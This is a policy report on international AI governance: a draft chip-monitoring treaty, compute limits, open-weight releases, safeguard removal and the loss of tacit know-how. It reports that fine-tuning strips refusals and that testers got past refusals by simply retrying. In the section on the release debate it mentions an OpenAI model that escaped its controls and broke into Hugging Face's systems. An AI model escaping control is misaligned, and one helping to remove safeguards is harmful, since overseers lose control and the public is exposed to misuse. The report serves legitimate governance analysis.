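Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially better than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

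They rejected tracking only new chips because the existing ones would be enough for a secret project. They also rejected voluntary declarations because they expected that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The draft would therefore give each country 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and either move it into a declared facility or place it under monitoring where it stood. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Governments would keep a register of the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, which would prevent the kind of exaggerated losses that worry plutonium auditors. Inspectors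 would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The draft would limit training by the total number of calculations. Developers could train models below 10²² without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the 10²⁴ limit. The draft would also ban further training above 10²³ for existing models, including those whose weights anyone can download.

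To check what the chips were doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, since training needs far more communication than inference. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The plan deals with the largest clusters first. These are the easiest to find and also the quickest to break the rules:

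| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | When the authors expect to have registered such clusters | How hard they are to find, in the authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

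The middle columns nearly match, so inspectors would reach most clusters at about the time their owners could first have broken the limit. However, the text of the agreement gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, while the paper's timetable allows two years for the smallest. A country could therefore miss the deadline without hiding anything, and the others would have to decide whether it was hiding clusters.

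The timetable also assumes that nobody is hiding a large cluster. By the same arithmetic, which is more generous than the 40 per cent used above, a million hidden H100s could reach the limit in about 17 minutes. The authors accept that the main difficulty is proving that a government has no secret project. They think smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They would look for hidden chips using sales records, intelligence, black-market informers and whistleblowers, none of which gives a known margin of error.

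The draft also repeats a problem from the 1950s. A council of the United States and China could approve surprise inspections, but only by consensus. Each country could therefore apparently block inspections on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have used its veto under Vyshinsky's plan. The authors expect both governments to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

### Costs and objections

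The paper acknowledges that the agreement would have drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and a government could misuse the power to watch data centres and researchers. The paper argues that the danger of misused power is far greater without an agreement, since whoever controlled a superintelligence could have power that nobody could rival.

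Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has worked at Google and Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and a model's danger is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss real risks. Scher and colleagues agree that compute is a stand-in for what a model can do. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. They add that if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year. A limit of 16 chips would fall below two within two years and would soon cover ordinary home computers. The draft therefore also restricts some research.

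Another objection is that the plan leaves the chips in existence. A country that withdrew could use its registered chips immediately, without having hidden any. The authors considered having governments destroy the chips and close the factories, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they are optimistic that governments would act in time against a country that broke out, and because people would lose the use of existing AI.

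Other researchers have focused on checking what known chips are doing. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But engineers have yet to build or properly test most of the technology. Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 study, expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips secure enough for remote monitoring. None of these methods would help with a chip that inspectors did not know about.

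### What governments are asking for

American policy in late 2026 is far from such an inventory. Export licences and prosecutions are meant to keep chips out of China, and they do not require the United States to disclose how many it has. ChinaTalk argues that Washington lacks the information to know even how China uses its compute, and recommends that sellers of chips and cloud services identify their customers, as banks do. That would improve the American estimate of China's capacity but give China no way to check America's capacity.

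China would have more reason than the United States to want the count checked. If 72 per cent of the 2025 stock is in the United States, a 5 per cent error there would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of China. A 5 per cent error in China would be about 100,000. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1955, but it still resisted inspection because secrecy protected the weaker side.

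Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They therefore proposed starting with smaller steps. The two countries would track their own chips, make limited declarations of what they had and begin working together on inspection methods. The stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime, and the researchers warned that each year of delay makes it harder to trace.

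## Whether releasing model weights is irreversible

If inspectors lose track of a file of model weights, whoever has it can make any number of copies, whereas losing track of a chip leaves only one chip missing. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict further training of models whose weights are already public, but governments could not use it to get the files back.

### What the holder of a weights file can do

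Most of the cost of a model goes into finding the right weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer knowing. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of what the developer spent.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models that anyone may download. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes about six hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. Running the model is harder, because just holding the weights in memory takes at least 35 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each. Those would have cost about $1.1 million in 2025, which many companies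 and universities, and some criminal groups, could afford.

Every copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place. Stealing a copy therefore creates no inventory difference like the one that might reveal a theft of plutonium.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases to show why developers cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran only on computers the company controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were later downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have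 published a better version but could not have removed the faulty one from anybody's computer.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI describes these options as "lost permanently".

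### Published, secret and stolen weights

Unlike a state that hides a nuclear weapon, a developer that releases model weights does so publicly. Moonshot said in October that it would publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that it had. Every government knows that the model exists and can test what it does, but not who has copies or what they are using them for. Download counts hardly help, since a laboratory may download a model fifty times, or download it once and copy it to fifty machines.

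A public release gives nobody the monopoly that a country with hidden bombs would have in a disarmed world, because rivals can download K3.1 Pro too. The danger is that many people have the model, including some whom no government can deter.

Weights that a government has stolen or keeps secret are much more like a hidden stockpile. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. His example was China, but a rival could fear the same of an American laboratory.

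Suppose two governments agreed to delete every model above a certain level of ability. Inspectors could watch each government erase its declared copies, but could not establish that nobody had kept another. Past production at least limits how much plutonium a state could be hiding, whereas a single copy of a model is enough to make more. Records of how a state used its chips might reveal that it had trained an undeclared model, but not how many copies existed. The owner of a hidden copy would still need chips to run it, so in practice a ban on secret models would depend on how well inspectors could count chips.

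Model weights can be stolen without anyone noticing. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. That leak was easy to detect because the leaker wanted others to have the file, whereas a spy would try to hide the theft. Developers can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, K3.1 Pro's weights would take 26 days to send, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee who could remove a disk.

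Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot make the model closed again. Keeping the model closed lets the developer decide later whether to publish, but only as long as nobody steals the file.

### How far open models are behind

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 include K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 from China's Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 from France's Mistral, and Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. On some tests they match the best closed models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points in October, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and three other leading closed models had 53. No open-weight model had done so well against the best closed models before.

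The gap depends heavily on the test. These are some of the percentages that Amazon published with Ergo:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a common coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

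K3.1 Pro is ahead of both closed models on the common coding test but more than 20 points behind them on the private one. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own business and kept them out of training data, so no developer could have prepared for them. The tasks may favour Ergo, but that would not explain why K3.1 Pro fell so far behind Opus 5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 tests, also shows open models further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

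Other estimates fall in or near this range. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on an index that combines many tests. AISI found that the best open models did about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months by October 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

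### Whether safeguards survive further training

Developers protect closed models partly with separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those programs. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

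Removing the safeguards from an open model takes little work at present. People have already published thousands of versions of open models with the refusals removed. AISI's staff reported that safeguards hardly impeded their hacking tests in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but completed them when the staff tried again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests may miss this.

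Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for malicious tasks to test how dangerous the model could become in hostile hands. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, OpenAI concluded that the copy was no more dangerous than models already available, and then published gpt-oss's weights. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed. OpenAI sensibly assumed that its safeguards would fail and tested what would happen then. But its standard weakens with every release, because each new model adds to what is "already available".

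A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and others removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data, then tried to teach them the missing material using up to 300 million word fragments of it. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, and they were hundreds of times smaller than K3.1 Pro.

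Filtering does not always work. Another team found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering has lasting effects when developers remove a whole field of science, but not when they remove examples of rude language or a very narrow topic. They do not know whether it can work for hacking, where the skills for attack and defence overlap.

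Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried a version of this by removing hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also explained how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls that account frank and unusual for a product launch. The reduction probably helps against people who use the model unmodified, but people who train it further may be able to undo it, because K3.1 Pro is still very good at programming and has most of the skills that hacking requires.

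### What governments can still control after a release

Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models, could remove a model's files, and the large cloud companies could refuse to run the model. That would stop casual users but not anyone who had already downloaded the files, and other sites could offer them the next day. Licences are even less effective, and Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

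Governments can control large-scale use of a model better than possession of it. Somebody who wants to run thousands of copies of K3.1 Pro needs a data centre that inspectors would probably notice. A single copy needs only 35 H100s, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have trouble finding a cluster that small. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also keeps shrinking. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip match the best performance in the world from a year or less earlier.

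American lawmakers have mostly focused on closed models. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The bill excludes open-weight models, whose developers could not comply. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models for hacking risks also excludes them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

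A developer that has released one model's weights can still keep its next model closed, or a government can forbid it to publish the next model's weights. A developer can also offer a model through its own services before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did for almost two weeks with K3.1 Pro, and use that time to look for unexpected misuse while it can still decide against publishing.

Finally, defenders can prepare in ways that work whether or not anyone knows who has copies of the weights. AISI's researchers treat the lag between closed and open models as time for companies with access to the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses. For biology, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

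### How long an old model stays dangerous

Released weights do not degrade, but they become outdated as developers release better models. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Eight months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also an open-weight model, scored 152. Anyone planning an attack would choose the newer model, so gpt-oss-120b now adds little to what they could do without it. Defenders have also fixed many of the weaknesses that attackers could have used it to find.

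This comfort depends on better models continuing to be released. If governments stopped all new releases tomorrow, the best open model at that point would remain the best one available to anyone without a laboratory, and it would go out of date much more slowly.

Further training also extends a model's life. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, which raised its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks from 56 to 61 per cent. Moonshot did this training itself, but anyone with the weights and enough chips could do something similar. A test on the day of release can therefore underestimate what the model can eventually do.

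New information can also make an old model useful. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers showed that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A model can be useful for this without being the best in the world if it produces the attack before users receive the update.

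Low prices help attackers who need many attempts. AISI paid about $85 for one long run of a simulated attack on a company network with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### The argument over release

The debate became heated in July 2026 after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with an open letter against restrictions on open-weight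 models, and Google and OpenAI later signed it.

杨 summarised the letter for Chinese readers in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*. The companies argued that open weights strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI beyond a few owners. They also said that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be broken into, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. Some signatories had commercial reasons to agree. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people can run models. But the arguments do not depend on the signatories' motives. If only three companies had capable models, those companies and the governments that regulate them would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

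Open weights also help safety researchers. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent scientists study a model close to the frontier. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that had escaped its controls broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. Henry Papadatos of the French group SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. In The Next Web's report, he says that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

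Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a developer can release a model should depend on the evidence that it is safe. Under their tiered system, a developer could publish a weak model freely, would have to pass stricter tests for a stronger one, and might have to limit the weights of the most capable models to verified users with an approved purpose. At present each developer decides alone. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable tests.

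The weakness of the top tier is that each verified user still has a copy of the weights, which could leak. If 500 laboratories receive the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking them, the chance that none does in a given year is 0.99 to the 500th power, or less than 1 per cent. Researchers could instead study the weights on the developer's computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, thinks this can be a better trade-off, though it still carries some risk of a leak.

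Mowshowitz would stop releases above some level of ability, because he thinks nothing can make the weights of a sufficiently advanced model safe to publish. He admits that this level has turned out to be higher than he expected. He also disputes the argument that withholding weights concentrates power. He thinks it would leave people freer, because he expects governments to watch everyone if dangerous models are on everyone's computers. This is plausible if models become as dangerous as he expects, but many of his opponents think they will not.

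Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models and wants safety tests to be mandatory for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He doubts the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where he fears a model could help make a pandemic virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. A month earlier he had said that governments should be able to have the release of an unsafe model "blocked or reversed", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. The release of open weights can only be blocked, not reversed, so the tests would have to come before it. He acknowledges that they would also have to be global, because one country that allowed publication would supply all the others.

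### When a release would rule out an agreement

Model weights cannot be recalled once they are published, but governments could still agree to stop training or publishing stronger models. Such an agreement would leave existing models alone, much as the cutoff proposed in 1957 would have left existing bombs alone. Governments could no longer enforce a rule that nobody may have the abilities of a model already in circulation.

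How much the release of a model's weights matters depends on what the model can do on a few chips. If an attack needs thousands of copies working for months, inspectors may find the data centre. If one copy on 35 chips is enough, they probably won't. The harm also depends on how fast defenders can catch up. A model that finds weaknesses in software does most of its damage before companies install fixes. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be much worse, because a single success could kill millions of people and defenders would need years to catch up. Once the weights of such a model were published, no agreement could keep that ability out of private hands, and governments would have to fall back on controlling laboratory materials.

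It is uncertain how close open models are to that level. AISI's 2026 comparison covered only hacking, and its researchers warn against drawing conclusions about other abilities. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse, but they did not take this as proof of safety. They feared that people might discover only after a model's release that it had crossed a dangerous threshold.

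The lag offers some protection against that. Closed models usually reach a new ability first, so if testers found a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments would have perhaps 4 to 10 months before an open model matched it. They could use that time to agree on a limit for releases, but only if they had already decided who would do the testing and what result would stop a release.

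## Whether know-how can be limited once it has spread

A government that recalled every copy of a dangerous AI model would still have to worry about the people who know how to train another. The bomb posed the same problem. In a 1995 article, which became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the usual view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that if every state stopped designing and making the weapons for about two generations, much of the skill might be lost, and anyone who wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it.

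### What bomb designers could not write down

The argument depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully put into words and therefore pass on through practice. Riding a bicycle is an example, since hardly anybody learns it from a manual. Such a skill disappears when the last people who have it die without training successors, even though a drawing of a bomb can survive in an archive for centuries.

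MacKenzie and Spinardi took their first evidence from Los Alamos. By 1943 physicists understood the chain reaction well, and Eugene Wigner expected that designing a bomb would be "easy and obvious" once there was enough plutonium. The first plan was for a laboratory of 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the trouble came from practical work, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles, and the laboratory used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of tests.

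They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction good if the bomb's measured yield was within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because "it's too dynamic".

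Even countries that had another country's bomb design took years to copy it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. None of those scientists knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

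The evidence has weaknesses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi point out several of them. These countries had to produce fissile material at the same time, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Some of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and had a reason to stress that computers could not replace their judgment. The first bombs that other countries tested all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire.

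An American experiment in the 1960s also counts against the thesis. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded within about three years. But they did not have to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi had found that building a weapon was the harder part.

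Anyone starting again would also know that a bomb is possible, and could learn many of the necessary skills in the civil nuclear industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore claimed only that lost skill would slow a country that tried to rearm, perhaps by enough for others to notice.

The erosion of know-how is compatible with the usual view that the knowledge itself is permanent. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Ford, who thinks weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence but allows that Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase the knowledge. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament last, along with dismantling the institutions and materials that support a weapons programme.

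### What AI developers know

Some of what AI developers know is in published papers and code, which governments cannot recall any more than they can recall released weights. This published knowledge includes the methods with the largest measured efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which another Google team published in 2022.

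AI laboratories keep their newer techniques secret, but employees can take those secrets to new jobs, and rivals can rediscover them. Rivals also gain from knowing that something works, as did the countries that built nuclear weapons after the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, using less computation.

The staff's experience most resembles the bomb designers' skill. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many new ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the computation needed for a small training run but cuts it a thousandfold for a very large one. Researchers can discover such differences only by testing a method at many sizes. A ban on large training runs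 would therefore stop people from gaining this experience, much as a nuclear test ban stops designers from checking their judgment. If the ban lasted for decades, some of the skill would probably fade.

### How quickly a training limit would weaken

Estimates of how quickly better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, says the computation needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses a factor of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a factor of about ten when it compares models directly, but the individual comparisons range from 2 to 400 and the paper describes the method as unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress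 Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure by weighting the results for different levels of ability. The median of those results is 16, according to Ho.

Suppose governments banned training above 10²⁴ calculations today, as the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would, and methods went on improving. If the computation needed falls by a factor a each year, then after three years a legal run could achieve what would take 10²⁴ × a³ calculations with today's methods. The last column uses the draft's own estimate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster an owner could keep unregistered, would take two years to reach the limit now:

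| Yearly reduction in computation needed | What a legal run could match after three years, in calculations with today's methods | Calculations then needed to match today's limit | Time this would take 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3 months |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 18 hours |

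If training efficiency triples each year, the largest legal run in late 2029 would be equivalent to about a twentieth of Grok 4's training, and if it grows tenfold each year, to twice Grok 4's training. A run of 10²² calculations, which needs no permission under the draft, would match a run at today's limit after a little over four years at the slower rate, or two years at the faster one.

There are good reasons to doubt the bottom row. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would mean methods became a million times more efficient between them, yet the two models do not look that different. Much of the gain probably came from better training data, including text written by larger models. In an early demonstration of distillation, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's ability for 3 per cent of the computation. A developer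 could use distillation to reproduce existing abilities under the limit, but would have more trouble using it to surpass the best model available as a teacher.

Some of the gain also came from training larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in its experiments that the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older network at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times at 10²³, though nobody ran the experiment near that size. Developers held below a fixed limit could not get the larger gains, so past rates of progress may overstate how fast the limit would weaken. However, Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. A treaty that also restricted research would make the limit weaken even more slowly, which is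 the main reason its proponents want one.

### Gains without a new model

A training limit does not restrict improvements people make to a model they already have. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways to make such improvements.

A user can have a model do more computing for each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or combining many attempts. With one such technique, a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights matched a larger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

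Another way is to build a better system around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, which it used to find a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025 a group backed by the Chinese state built a complicated hacking system on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Designing such a system takes skill, but anyone can copy the design once it is public. A state can also combine a model with things the model's developer never had, such as secret data on software flaws or pathogens.

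Safety tests before release can therefore miss what a model will be able to do a year later. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing after release and ask what someone with a given budget and amount of time could get the model to do. Cloud companies might watch for unusual bursts of computing, though Goemans and colleagues concede that this raises privacy and cost problems and might not distinguish an attacker from an ordinary heavy user.

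One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do. Most of the impressive systems use models at or near the frontier, and extra reasoning would not have made GPT-2 a competent hacker. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model matters, but reply that these gains give more people access to dangerous abilities even if the limit stays the same.

A government could therefore honour a treaty's training limit completely while its existing models became more useful every year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that using more computing power when models answer questions could weaken their plan. They would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which they say would require more invasive measures.

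### When AI systems do the research

MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was a fair description when programmers had to write out every rule. Modern models learn from examples and practice, a little as apprentices do, and acquire skills that nobody has written down. Copying a model's weights copies those skills, even though nobody can read the weights as instructions. A bomb designer's apprentice needed five years to become useful, but a copy of a model has all the original's skill as soon as it is running.

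It is an open question how much of a researcher's skill AI models have picked up. Data from OpenAI suggest that AI is already helping with demanding work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. This measures how much difficult programming people finished with AI's help, but gives little indication of whether the AI could have chosen what to work on.

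Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether automated research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Earlier models treated many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. He objects that no number of first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His objection resembles MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that designing nuclear weapons depends on the tacit knowledge of experienced designers.

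He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a chip can do. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do some tasks, the humans doing those tasks limit the pace of research. Even an AI that can do nearly every task would have to spread the same chips over more work if it became no more efficient. Research can accelerate by itself only if both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

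In the model, this means that the rates of return on efficiency and capability must each exceed one. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing its recent growth rate, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86. The result is 1.07, so doubling the total research ever done makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to keep the process going. His estimate for capability is 3.45, well above one. It is based on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

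When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency figure is especially uncertain. It comes mainly from the falling price of using open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and the data cover few models over a short period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) explains the method.

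The result still matters for a treaty, because a freeze on chips would create roughly the conditions he assumes. If he is right that acceleration is plausible with fixed hardware, governments could not rely on counting chips alone to stop AI from advancing. But his model leaves out the computation needed for experiments and for training new models, and a training limit would restrict both.

Automated researchers would also have to work together. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of them might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. Los Alamos had the same difficulty, and its designers' judgment was partly collective, since senior staff reviewed every proposal. Copying a single model would not reproduce a whole organisation, although a developer could presumably also save and copy the instructions for running a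 team of models.

If models acquire most of these skills, the friction MacKenzie and Spinardi describe will largely disappear. Today's AI researchers would retire during a forty-year halt, but a file of weights from 2026 would still work in 2066 on any computer that could run it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. AI companies already report that their models speed up the companies' own research, so some of that opportunity has probably gone.

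### Limits on research itself

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI models more capable or that would help someone evade inspection. They call such bans controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they see no way to maintain a limit on training without them. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady yearly gains, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's might need so little computation that counting chips would be useless.

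They think a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the researchers. Developers doing medium-sized training runs would have to use methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the ban. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

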